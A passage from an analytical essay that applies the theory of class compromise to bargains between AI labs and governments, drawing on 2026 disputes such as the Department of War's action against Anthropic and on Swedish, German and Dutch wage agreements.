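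A stricter condition did somewhat better at predicting who would cooperate. The condition is that a player would still cooperate with a partner who was as likely to cheat throughout as to cooperate until cheated. This depends on a fourth payoff, *S*, which a player gets by cooperating with a cheat. The threshold becomes (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*) / (*T* − *S*), or 0.6 when *S* is 0. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that most players defected in some treatments even above this threshold, and states and labs are unlikely to get fourteen practice games before they bargain.

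### Problems that firms cannot solve alone

Wright traced the benefits of strong unions to conflicts among capitalists. When labour is scarce, each firm is tempted to outbid the others for workers. If all do, wages rise faster than productivity and inflation follows. Each union is also tempted to claim as much as it can while the shortage lasts. A union movement that covers most of the economy can restrain both firms and unions by holding its own members to an agreed wage and acting against firms that depart from it. A middling union can call a strike, but it cannot promise an employer that rival firms and other unions will show the same restraint.

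This happens in what Wright called the sphere of exchange, meaning mainly the labour market. Firms have a second problem there, since each would like to pay its own workers little and sell to other firms' well-paid workers. Widespread unionisation stops individual firms from paying less than the others, which supports demand for everyone's goods.

Inside the firm, managers need employees to share what they know and accept new technology. Employees do so more readily when a works council protects their jobs, but managers must then negotiate changes they could once have ordered. Wright quoted the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who wrote that German capital regarded worker participation in management as "a thoroughly mixed blessing" and resisted its extension.

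Political parties allied with labour bring higher taxes and more generous benefits, which capitalists dislike, but they can also make agreements more credible. Until the mid-1980s, Swedish unions' ties to the governing party gave workers more confidence that deals would hold.

Wright speculated that globalisation would weaken the benefits to capitalists in exchange and politics, because a firm that sells abroad depends less on the wages of workers at home. Tougher competition might, however, make cooperation inside the firm more valuable. Similarly, a state that can restrain only domestic AI labs may offer less to a lab whose most dangerous rival is abroad.

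### The labs' own prisoner's dilemma

Labs have a problem that a strong state might solve. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no lab could risk slowing down alone.

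Labs could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety. It also quotes a leading lab saying it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Taken at face value, this is how a player in an assurance game would behave. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lab would race ahead once its rivals had stopped. But a lab that planned to race ahead would also have reason to say this, so the statement is weak evidence of which game the labs are in.

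*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, comes closest to modelling how a stronger regulator affects AI companies. One firm builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A second firm adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer still. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

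In the simplest numerical case, with revenue split equally, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns about 0.19. If the regulator requires only the second firm to reach 0.49, the first firm stops investing in safety because it knows the second must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the first firm's profit rises to about 0.25, and the second firm's almost disappears. If the regulator instead requires the first firm to reach 0.5 and the second to reach 1, safety rises to twice the unregulated level and each firm earns 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this through an informal promise, because the second would have cut its investment once the first had invested.

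The weak rule backfires because it covers only one firm and demands slightly less safety than the two would have achieved anyway. Laufer and colleagues also proved that minimums only slightly above the unregulated levels benefit both firms if they apply to both. So which firms a rule covers may matter more than how strict it is. The result also complicates the reverse J, since one firm gains from the weak rule at the other's expense. Cooperation may be harder among frontier labs than in the model, where the firms are partners in a supply chain and customers pay them for safety. Rival labs may earn nothing from each other's precautions.

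### Reasons to resist the climb

Wright did not test his curve with systematic data, and he acknowledged that direct evidence for its shape was hard to find. He noted that top executives are much richer in the United States than in countries with strong labour movements, which fits the curve's high left-hand side, but many other differences could explain it. Calmfors and Driffill found that economies did best with either very centralised or very decentralised wage bargaining. This gives the upturn some indirect support, though a healthy economy is only a rough guide to capitalists' interests. *Class struggle and distribution in the United States* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2025) found that workers' power could affect the long-run distribution of income after the war. That is evidence that power helps workers, but the upturn requires it to help capitalists too.

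Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Wright accepted that employers resist unions less where unions benefit them. Strong unions and contented employers may therefore occur together partly because contented employers let unions grow.

Even if the curve is right, capitalists still do best when the working class is disorganised, so they have reason to fight the first steps towards a stronger one. Wright thought that American labour law and weak job protection kept unions on the falling part of the curve, where each gain in union strength leaves employers worse off. American employers campaign against unions whenever they can. Swedish unions were already past the low point, and employers there put more effort into working with them.

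Employers may also resist near the second peak. In the 1970s, Swedish unions proposed using union-run funds to buy controlling stakes in companies. Wright thought the plan might have served firms' medium-term profits, but employers attacked it fiercely. He suggested that capitalists may see a very strong labour movement as a threat because a little more power would let it take over their investment decisions.

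### Weak, middling and strong regulators

Extending the argument from workers to regulators is an inference. It suggests that labs would most prefer a weak regulator, because it cannot punish them. They can sign pledges that require little of them and ignore the regulator's other demands.

A moderately powerful regulator can fine a lab or delay a release, but cannot make the lab's rivals accept the same limits. For example, the June 2026 export control directive on two Anthropic models burdened one company and left its competitors free to carry on. Labs in this position are constrained by regulation but get no relief from the race. They have the most reason to fight, so a government should expect a truce at best.

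A strong regulator could inspect every major lab and punish any that cheated. It would also need to keep other agencies and state legislatures from reopening the terms, much as a union controls its own members. It could then assure a lab that slowing down would not let a rival take the market, an assurance no lab can secure on its own.

A strong regulator is hard to build in small steps, because the government must first pass through a stage where the regulator is only moderately strong, and each step gives labs a reason to block the next. Labs should still prefer a strong regulator to a moderately strong one. They may support a strong one once they conclude, perhaps after a serious accident, that a weak one is no longer an option.

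Amodei's recent positions fit this pattern. In June he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown could protect a leader's position as well as the public. If the leading lab also wrote the terms, the result could be closer to Wright's illusory compromise than to his positive one.

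Labs may also fear that a regulator strong enough to stop their rivals could one day decide what they are allowed to build. If so, they would probably want legal limits on its powers as a condition of accepting it.

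## What can labs and states offer each other, and what can they threaten?

A lab that accepts a strong regulator gives up some control over its products, so it will want something in return. The theory of class compromise suggests what the two sides might trade and how each might hurt the other. The table applies the theory's terms to labs and states, and every row is an inference.

| Wage bargain | Safety bargain |
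|---|---|
| Workers consent to private profit | The state lets labs build and sell powerful models |
| Capitalists promise to invest and to raise wages later | Labs promise safety work, disclosure, restraint and a share of the gains |
| Militancy, the share of profit that workers demand now | The severity of the limits that the state demands now |
| Disinvestment | Delay, relocation or withheld services |
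| Confiscation | Nationalisation |

Militancy is the hardest of these to apply to labs and states. Przeworski could express it as a single number, but a state's demands, which also range from mild to severe, have no such measure. A requirement to show the state a model 30 days before release costs a lab little. Requiring proof that a model is safe before anyone may use it could cost the lab most of its income, and would amount to confiscation if no lab could supply the proof.

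### Where the translation fails

Workers want capitalists to invest more, but a state can't simply want more AI investment, because the money that makes a lab's next model more useful may also make it more dangerous. The state therefore needs a promise about what kind of investment the lab will make, which is harder to check than the total amount invested.

Workers who lose one wage round can recover the money in the next, but nobody can compensate a society after a large enough catastrophe. The threat of making the lab pay is also limited by what the lab is worth. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the lab is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $1 billion. The lab therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on preventing the accident, while society would gain from spending up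 to $10 billion. Retaliation in later rounds, which sustains cooperation in repeated games, does not help either if the catastrophe leaves no normal later round. So a safety bargain has to rely more on inspection beforehand than a wage bargain does. However, a catastrophe would also hurt the lab's staff and owners, which gives the two sides a common interest that they would lack in a wage dispute.

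The state asks for restraint, enforces the agreement, and also buys the product. As a customer, it may want a model with fewer safeguards than the lab is willing to sell. Unlike Przeworski's workers, who never ask for lower wages, a state can ask for less safety, as the US government did in 2026.

### What a state can pay with

A state can offer a lab protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards. A lab could choose to be certified by one of these bodies and would then face a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the lab for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The lab would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body found that it had stopped complying.

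Ball's case for the trade starts with older technologies such as the telephone. People defrauded by phone cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence has even more uses than a telephone line, so it is hard to name a misuse that a lab could not have foreseen. A court that held labs liable for every foreseeable misuse would make them answer for much of what people do. Ball also worried that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first safety standards as they ruled on individual accidents.

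Because joining is voluntary, a lab will join only if it expects to gain. Suppose a lab expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, and certification, including the extra safety work, costs $30 million. The lab joins because certification costs less than the lawsuits. If the legislature has already capped damages, reducing the expected cost of lawsuits to $20 million, the lab stays out. A state that wants to trade liability protection for safety should therefore not grant that protection beforehand.

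Ball's scheme also addresses the risk that labs will shop for the most lenient auditor. If the commission finds that a private body ignored violations, it can revoke that body's licence, and every lab the body certified loses its protection. A careful lab therefore has reason to avoid a body that is lenient with other labs. Ball admitted that this was a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to use it if one body certified most of the leading labs, because revoking that body's licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Protecting labs from lawsuits also leaves the public to bear some of the losses. Victims could still sue whoever misused the model, but that person will often have much less money than the lab.

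OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, instead makes preemption the main return for labs. Once a federal framework for severe AI risks was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Under that framework, labs would have to test for these risks, publish their methods, hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough staff. OpenAI did not ask for the kind of liability protection Ball proposes, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, though Ball's protection has enough exceptions that it is not a blanket one.

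OpenAI says laws in California, New York and Illinois already contain the core of these duties, so accepting them would be a small concession. The federal evaluation is a larger one, but CAISI could only recommend changes and could not block a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the lab could release the model without penalty. The public would then bear the risk of a weak agency, and a later Congress could weaken the evaluations just by underfunding CAISI. Delaying each release until its evaluation was finished would create the opposite problem, since an understaffed CAISI could stop the whole industry. A compromise might let preemption lapse whenever CAISI's funding fell below an agreed level, which would give the labs their own reason to lobby for a capable evaluator.

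States also control land, permits and the power grid. Ball mentions a proposal by Arnab Datta and Tim Fist to relax federal permitting for large computing clusters if the data centres meet strict cybersecurity requirements. This exchange is easier to enforce than most, because the state can inspect the plans before it grants the permit. The state has less leverage over the company once the data centre is built, unless the permit needs renewing.

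In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, suggested a broader "grand bargain". The government would help the industry with electricity, skilled immigrants and protection against foreign spies, and the industry would help the government use AI for national security. Such a deal should be easy to start because each side badly wants what the other offers. But much of what the state would get is AI capability for its own use. Only the parts in which labs accept limits or oversight would count as a safety bargain, and officials could be tempted to trade those away for a better intelligence tool.

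### The Department of War and Anthropic

The most serious confrontation so far began over a contract. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

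On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat the company as indispensable and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

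Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The talks continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and said they were "very close here".

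The state's strongest threat came from its influence over other customers' contracts with Anthropic. As a customer itself, the Department could take away at most $200 million over two years. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the full set of measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, mostly by harming its other business.

In Fearon's terms, the threat worsened Anthropic's outside option, which should have made the company more willing to settle. Anthropic said it refused because dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. It may also have counted on the courts, which did change what the government could credibly threaten. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company had not had a proper hearing, and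 that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The Department could still buy from other suppliers.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the two judges in the majority reasoned that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law if it is able to manipulate a product to deny the government its use, whatever its motive. Anthropic had no "kill switch", but it trains each new version of Claude, and the Department would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would face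 the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November, the government could exclude a lab from the Department's supply chain for insisting on safety terms, but could not order the rest of the economy to stop doing business with it.

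The dispute also shows how hard it is for either side to stay united. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several trade associations, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's collapsed. The government was also divided. In April, while the Department was defending the exclusion in court, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how agencies could use Mythos.

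Even if the Department had accepted Anthropic's two limits, they would probably have been a weak safeguard. They were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Department did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

### A voluntary review that was hard to refuse

The June 2026 episode began with a much milder measure, an executive order Trump signed on June 2 for a voluntary framework. Under it, labs would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to a commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the president could not have imposed it anyway without some authority from Congress.

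Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether the scheme would work, because it was unclear what labs would get in return for taking part.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result chaotic. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's citizenship. The models returned on July 1.

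OpenAI had meanwhile finished GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. The administration had approved a general release, according to reports on July 8.

Conner called the outcome a de facto licensing system in Lawfare, and gave the fullest argument for this view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step creates a licence, but that after the government had pulled one company's models off the market, its next request to another company was voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal advocacy group, but people with very different politics agreed. *What Should Be Done*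 (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, recalls that its author had predicted an involuntary approval system as soon as Trump signed the order.

The sequence fits that reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to a slower release, and outsiders don't know what officials told the company. The motive for the export controls is also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic and was not seriously alarmed by the model. Conner himself allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

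Whatever the motive, a threat like this is badly designed for getting labs to behave safely. A threat works only if the party that complies can expect to escape it. Suppose a lab gains *G* by breaking an agreement and loses *F* if the state punishes it. The state punishes a lab that breaks the agreement with probability *b*, and a lab that keeps it with probability *k*. Keeping the agreement pays when

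(*b* − *k*) × *F* ≥ *G*.

Let *G* be 2 and *F* be 10. If the state catches half of all breaches and never punishes a lab that complies, the left side is 5 and the lab complies. If compliant labs also face a 40 percent chance of punishment, because the rules are secret or officials bear grudges, the left side falls to 1 and the lab does better by breaking the agreement, even though the penalty is just as large. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That sort of policy raises *k*.

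Discretion can also be valuable to officials because it gives them leverage over labs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that when a lab needs only government approval to start earning revenue, an administration can extract concessions that at first serve the public interest but eventually give it control over speech. This risk gives labs another reason to want legal limits on a regulator, even if they have to accept stricter rules in exchange.

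### Is nationalisation a credible threat?

A state taking over a lab is equivalent to workers seizing the means of production. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was a partial version of this, since it would have commandeered the company's product but left its owners in place.

A full takeover would face legal obstacles unless Congress backed it. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited that decision in Anthropic's case. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation, and a company that investors expect to grow quickly would be very expensive.

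The practical problem with seizing a model is worse, because rivals could soon surpass it. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a replacement to improve on it. The appeals court in Washington treated this as the reason the Department would go on depending on the company. A government that seized the current model would need the researchers to build the next one, and they could resign, perhaps even before the takeover, since Lange's warning about panic in that period applies to them as much as to investors.

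Nationalisation is a poor threat in an ordinary dispute over disclosure or testing, because carrying it out would hurt the state more than the lab's concession would help it. The threat becomes more believable after a disaster, or when leaders think one is close, because they will then care less about lost progress. But a takeover would not settle how much safety to require. In 2026 the Department of War was the side that wanted fewer restrictions, and a state-owned lab might have been unable to refuse.

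### Litigation, lobbying and exit

Litigation is the labs' counter-threat with the clearest record. Anthropic sued on March 9, and one court granted it protection within weeks. In April, the other court refused to suspend the Department's decision, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. Litigation seems to work best when officials have ignored procedure or punished speech, as Judge Lin found they had in this case. It would probably help less against a carefully written statute that applied to every lab.

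Lobbying can stop that statute from passing, or soften it, as happened in California and New York. It is less effective at securing lasting gains, because winning an official's favour doesn't bind that official or their successor. PYMNTS described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump and was reeling by late June.

Labs can also threaten to leave, but a frontier lab would find it hard to move. It would leave its data centres behind, and its staff, chip supply and best customers may be hard to replace elsewhere. Moving its headquarters would not free it from American export controls if it still used American technology. A lab can more persuasively warn that someone else will take its place. RANE's analysts warned that the June restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese developers, and Ball wrote that every month matters in the competition with China. This argument gives a lab influence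 even if it stays where it is, but only up to a point, because a state that believed it completely would never regulate anything.

Labs can also withhold their services, which is the threat closest to a strike. Anthropic took care not to make this threat and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Hegseth replied that many other vendors were available. But the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and required the company to keep supplying them in the meantime, which roughly indicates how long it expected to need Claude. A single lab's refusal therefore hurts the customer only until it has switched suppliers. To do lasting damage, the labs would have to refuse together, which is hard because they are competitors.

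### Do states depend on AI investment?

A state might be too dependent on the industry's spending to bargain hard. The general claim is that no government, whatever its politics, can take much from owners whose investment it needs. Przeworski and Wallerstein examined this claim in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), and Fiorio and colleagues later tested it on British incomes.

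They found that the claim is mostly false for policies already in force. A government could redistribute a great deal without reducing owners' reason to invest if it taxed only the profits they withdraw. Suppose a shareholder has $100 of profit, withdrawals are taxed at 40 percent and investments return 10 percent a year. She can withdraw the money now and keep $60, or invest it, withdraw $110 next year and keep $66. Waiting gains her 10 percent, the same as it would with no tax.

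The result changes if she expects the tax to rise to 50 percent next year. Investing would then leave her with $55, less than the $60 she can have today, so she withdraws the money. Investment falls before the government has done anything. The expectation of a policy can therefore do damage that the policy would not do once in place. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that states depend on capital in this dynamic sense.

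For AI, this suggests that strict rules need not drive investment away if they are steady and don't restrict safety research or construction. But rules that everyone expects to tighten could make investors hold back. They could also make a lab hurry to release a risky model while it still can, much as the shareholder hurries to take out her profits. Labs may be especially sensitive to expectations because much of their money comes from outside investors who are counting on future profits.

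America's biggest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects, much of it for AI. In an economy of about $30 trillion, every $300 billion is 1 percent of output. Officials have reason to be careful, because a sudden halt would measurably slow growth and perhaps affect the next election.

AI investment probably limits how abruptly a state can tighten its rules more than how strict the rules can finally be. It does not give the labs a veto, because a rule about testing the most capable models before release affects a small part of what data centres do, and companies that have already built them will want to keep them busy. Fiorio and colleagues' British evidence also counts against a veto. This argument is weaker for a small country that hosts few labs and competes with its neighbours for data centres.

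### Five tests for the historical cases

The theory and the events of 2026 suggest five conditions for a lasting bargain. Wage agreements, industry codes and negotiated rules have all existed long enough to show whether bargains that met these conditions did better.

1. Both sides gain compared with having no deal. Any costs to the public have to be counted separately.

2. Each side can bind its own members. A union has to restrain its locals and an employers' association has to restrain its firms. A government has to restrain its other departments and its successors, which the American government could not do in 2026 even within a single year.

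3. Each side can see breaches. The limits that Anthropic wanted from the Department of War would have failed here. Delay counts as a partial failure, because a party that can cheat for years before anyone notices has more to gain from cheating.

4. Breaches cost more than they gain. The expected penalty is what counts. If a firm gains $10 million by breaking a rule and has a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be above $40 million. It must also fall on those who break the rule and spare those who keep it.

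5. The parties can adjust the terms without ending the deal. Prices, technology and market shares all change, and a bargain that suited both sides when they signed it may later suit only one. But if one side can change the terms alone, the other has no promise to rely on.

When applying these tests, we have to judge each condition by what the parties could observe while the deal was still running. Otherwise, we could easily assume that a deal had good enforcement because it survived, or lacked it because it failed, and we would learn nothing from the cases.

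## Why did some national wage bargains last and others collapse?

Sweden supplied much of the evidence behind the theory of class compromise. From the late 1890s to the mid-1930s, it had perhaps the most turbulent labour market in Europe, according to Nycander's *Misunderstanding the Swedish Model*, but serious conflict was rare for more than thirty years after that. Central wage bargaining began to break up in the 1980s, and a looser arrangement replaced it in 1997.

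### How Swedish agreements became binding

In 1906 Sweden's trade union confederation, LO, and its employers' confederation, SAF, made their first national bargain. SAF accepted that workers could organise and bargain collectively, and in return LO accepted that employers could direct the work, hire and dismiss freely, and employ non-union workers.

At first, courts did not enforce such agreements. In 1901 an official commission described their influence as moral, not legal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that they were binding, and in 1928 Parliament set up a Labour Court to enforce them. LO called a short general strike in protest. *Continuity and Contract*, a history of Swedish employment contracts, describes one fear that trained judges might read hidden terms into the employers' right-to-manage clause, which most agreements contained. A strike over a new demand could then count as a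 breach of an existing agreement.

The court restrained employers as well. It made them keep their agreements and dealt severely with firms that discriminated against active union members. LO nominated some of the court's judges and rejected Communist demands to boycott it. So when the two sides negotiated their main bargain in the late 1930s, they had seen for almost ten years how the court treated each of them. Przeworski and Wallerstein assume this kind of certainty in their model.

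Nycander argues that employers settled partly because they could not get anti-union laws passed. From 1905 the Liberals and Social Democrats could block any new law, and they voted down one anti-union bill after another. They continued even after 1909, when about 300,000 workers joined a failed general strike and the unions went on to lose almost half their members. Employers who wanted to weaken the unions had to do it themselves, through lockouts that also stopped their own production. In Fearon's terms, the Liberals had worsened the employers' outside option.

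### What the two sides traded at Saltsjöbaden

In 1936 the Social Democratic government proposed a commission of the state, employers and unions on industrial peace. SAF refused to join and persuaded LO to negotiate with it directly. The two signed a Basic Agreement at Saltsjöbaden in December 1938.

Employers stopped using strikebreakers in practice, though not formally. They also agreed to give notice and consult before dismissing anyone they had employed for more than a year. Unions accepted set procedures for disputes, protection for neutral third parties, and limits on conflicts that threatened vital services. Both sides gained freedom from legislation, which was the agreement's purpose, according to Eurofound's *Efforts towards a new chapter in social dialogue* (2007).

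Each confederation could discipline its own members. SAF could fine firms that defied it, and from 1941 LO's leaders could veto any strike involving more than 3 percent of a union's members. The state's promise to stay out was much weaker, because the state had signed nothing and neither LO nor SAF could have stopped Parliament from legislating.

Communists rejected the whole exchange. Gösta Kempe's pamphlet, published in English as *Critique of the Saltsjöbaden Agreement* (2019), attacked it as class collaboration, which Wright called illusory compromise. Postwar wages count against that charge, because under central bargaining pay grew faster than productivity and labour's share of national income rose.

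### Central wage restraint

The Basic Agreement regulated conflict and did not set wages. In *The Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model*, Bengtsson (2022) examined some 1,500 pages of secret LO discussions from 1939 to 1959 and found no trace of the export industries acting as wage leaders. Many accounts say the agreement gave them that role because their employers could not pass higher pay on to foreign customers. In 1938 national agreements covered only 37 percent of LO's members. Throughout the 1940s, apart from wartime and postwar freezes, the working principle was "everyone get what you can". When a metalworker proposed more coordination in 1941, the foundry workers called it Soviet wage policy and the typographers threatened to leave.

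LO's economists had begun to estimate how much total pay could rise without harming the economy, and in 1951 LO's leaders proposed dividing that increase centrally. Their plan let total pay grow by 4 percent, with raises of 9 to 10 percent for farm and forestry workers. SAF also demanded central talks, and the two signed a central agreement in 1952.

Two LO economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, supplied the theory. Suppose three firms do similar work, and the weakest can afford a wage of 90 kronor, the next 100 and the strongest 130. If each firm bargained alone, the same job would pay three different wages. Rehn and Meidner wanted one wage, say 100. The weakest firm would have to improve or close, while the state helped its workers retrain and move. The strongest would keep an extra 30 for each worker and could use the money to expand. The government would limit its spending so that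 full employment did not cause inflation.

In this scheme, workers at the strongest firm gave up 30 kronor to its shareholders. As in Przeworski's model, this was worth their while only if the shareholders invested the money, but the wage agreements did not require them to.

Governments also found their part of the bargain difficult. Assar Lindbeck's *The Swedish Experiment* (1997) describes a division of labour in which unions and employers pursued equal incomes while the government in effect guaranteed full employment. From the mid-1970s, that guarantee led to a series of devaluations. If the government devalues whenever wages rise too fast, unions and employers don't lose much by letting them rise.

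### Wage-earner funds and the employers' exit

The first serious challenge to the bargain came from LO's own members. In the winter of 1969–70, almost 5,000 miners in the north struck for 57 days without their union's approval. In 1928, Parliament had capped the damages that the Labour Court could award against an individual striker at 200 kronor, and it had never raised the cap, although wages had multiplied since then.

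Between 1972 and 1976 Parliament passed laws on employee directors, job security, union representatives and workers' say in management, all of which the two sides had previously settled between themselves. LO usually gets the credit or the blame for these laws. Nycander disputes this, citing documents from the time. *Before the Breakdown of the Saltsjöbaden Spirit of Labour Market Cooperation*, a study of SAF's board minutes, found that the employers thought the parties of the centre were driving the competition for reform. Whoever was responsible, the state abandoned the self-restraint on which the 1938 exchange depended.

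In 1975 Meidner proposed a remedy for the extra profits that wage restraint left in strong firms. Companies would issue new shares each year to union-controlled funds. If the new shares were worth 2 percent of a company's equity each year, the funds would own half the company after 35 years. Employers saw this as breaking the 1938 settlement, in which they believed the Social Democrats had given up socialising industry. SAF changed its leadership in 1978 and began to campaign openly against social democracy. About 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a centre-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s.

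In the same year as the march, the engineering employers left the central wage round and signed a separate agreement with the metalworkers' union. Their firms competed abroad and needed skilled workers, but the central agreements had narrowed the gap between those workers' pay and everyone else's. The employers were also tired of paying wage drift, the extra rises negotiated at individual workplaces, on top of the central increase. Central talks resumed in some later years, but SAF withdrew from them for good in 1990.

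Uncoordinated bargaining also served both sides badly. Wages rose fast in the 1980s, but prices rose almost as fast. A financial crisis then raised unemployment from under 2 percent in 1990 to over 8 percent in 1993. After the government made clear it would legislate if the two sides could not find a better way to set wages, manufacturing unions and employers signed the Industry Agreement of 1997.

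Under this agreement, talks start three months before the old wage contract expires. Impartial chairs join in the last month and can delay a strike or lockout by two weeks. The resulting wage increase serves as the norm for the rest of the economy, and since 2000 a state mediation office has helped to defend that norm. The export industries thus became the wage leaders about sixty years later than is usually claimed. They were still setting the norm in the 2025 wage round, and an amended version of the Basic Agreement is still in force.

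### Germany, 1918

The German bargain began under a far greater threat, as workers' councils were taking over cities and employers feared losing their firms. On 15 November 1918, six days after the Kaiser's fall, the industrialist Hugo Stinnes and the union leader Carl Legien signed an agreement for the country's main employers' associations and unions.

Employers recognised the unions, stopped supporting the compliant ones they had financed, and granted an eight-hour day without loss of pay. In return, the unions accepted private ownership of the firms. The two sides set up a joint body to manage the economy. In a confidential reservation, the employers accepted the eight-hour day as permanent only if other industrial countries adopted it too.

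Neither side could keep its members committed to the agreement. The metalworkers, the largest union, left the joint body in 1919 because they thought the agreement had given away too much. Among employers, heavy industry in the Ruhr wanted longer hours as soon as revolution seemed unlikely. Inflation destroyed the unions' funds, and membership of the socialist unions fell from about 8 million in 1920 to about 4 million in 1924. A government decree of December 1923 again allowed longer working days, and the unions quit the joint body a few weeks later.

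Employers had made concessions to avoid expropriation, but by 1923 nobody was threatening it. A December 1918 decree that gave collective agreements legal force lasted longer, until the Nazis destroyed the unions in 1933.

### The Netherlands, 1982

When Dutch union and employer leaders met at Wassenaar in November 1982, roughly one worker in ten was unemployed and company profits were very low. Wages rose automatically with prices, and the unions agreed to give up the next increases. Employers dropped their blanket opposition to shorter hours, which unions hoped would spread the available work among more people.

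The accord was a short list of recommendations with no legal force, but a new government had announced that without an accord it would suspend the automatic increases by law. In less than a year, negotiators had rewritten about two thirds of the country's collective agreements in line with it. The government could also extend an industry's agreement to firms that had not signed it, which made undercutting harder.

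The Dutch renewed the arrangement in different forms in 1993, 2003 and 2013. They quarrelled badly in between, and in 2004 unions filled central Amsterdam with protesters over pensions and early retirement. But the leaders had a permanent joint foundation where they could meet, and the government could legislate if they failed to agree.

### Ireland, 1987 to 2009

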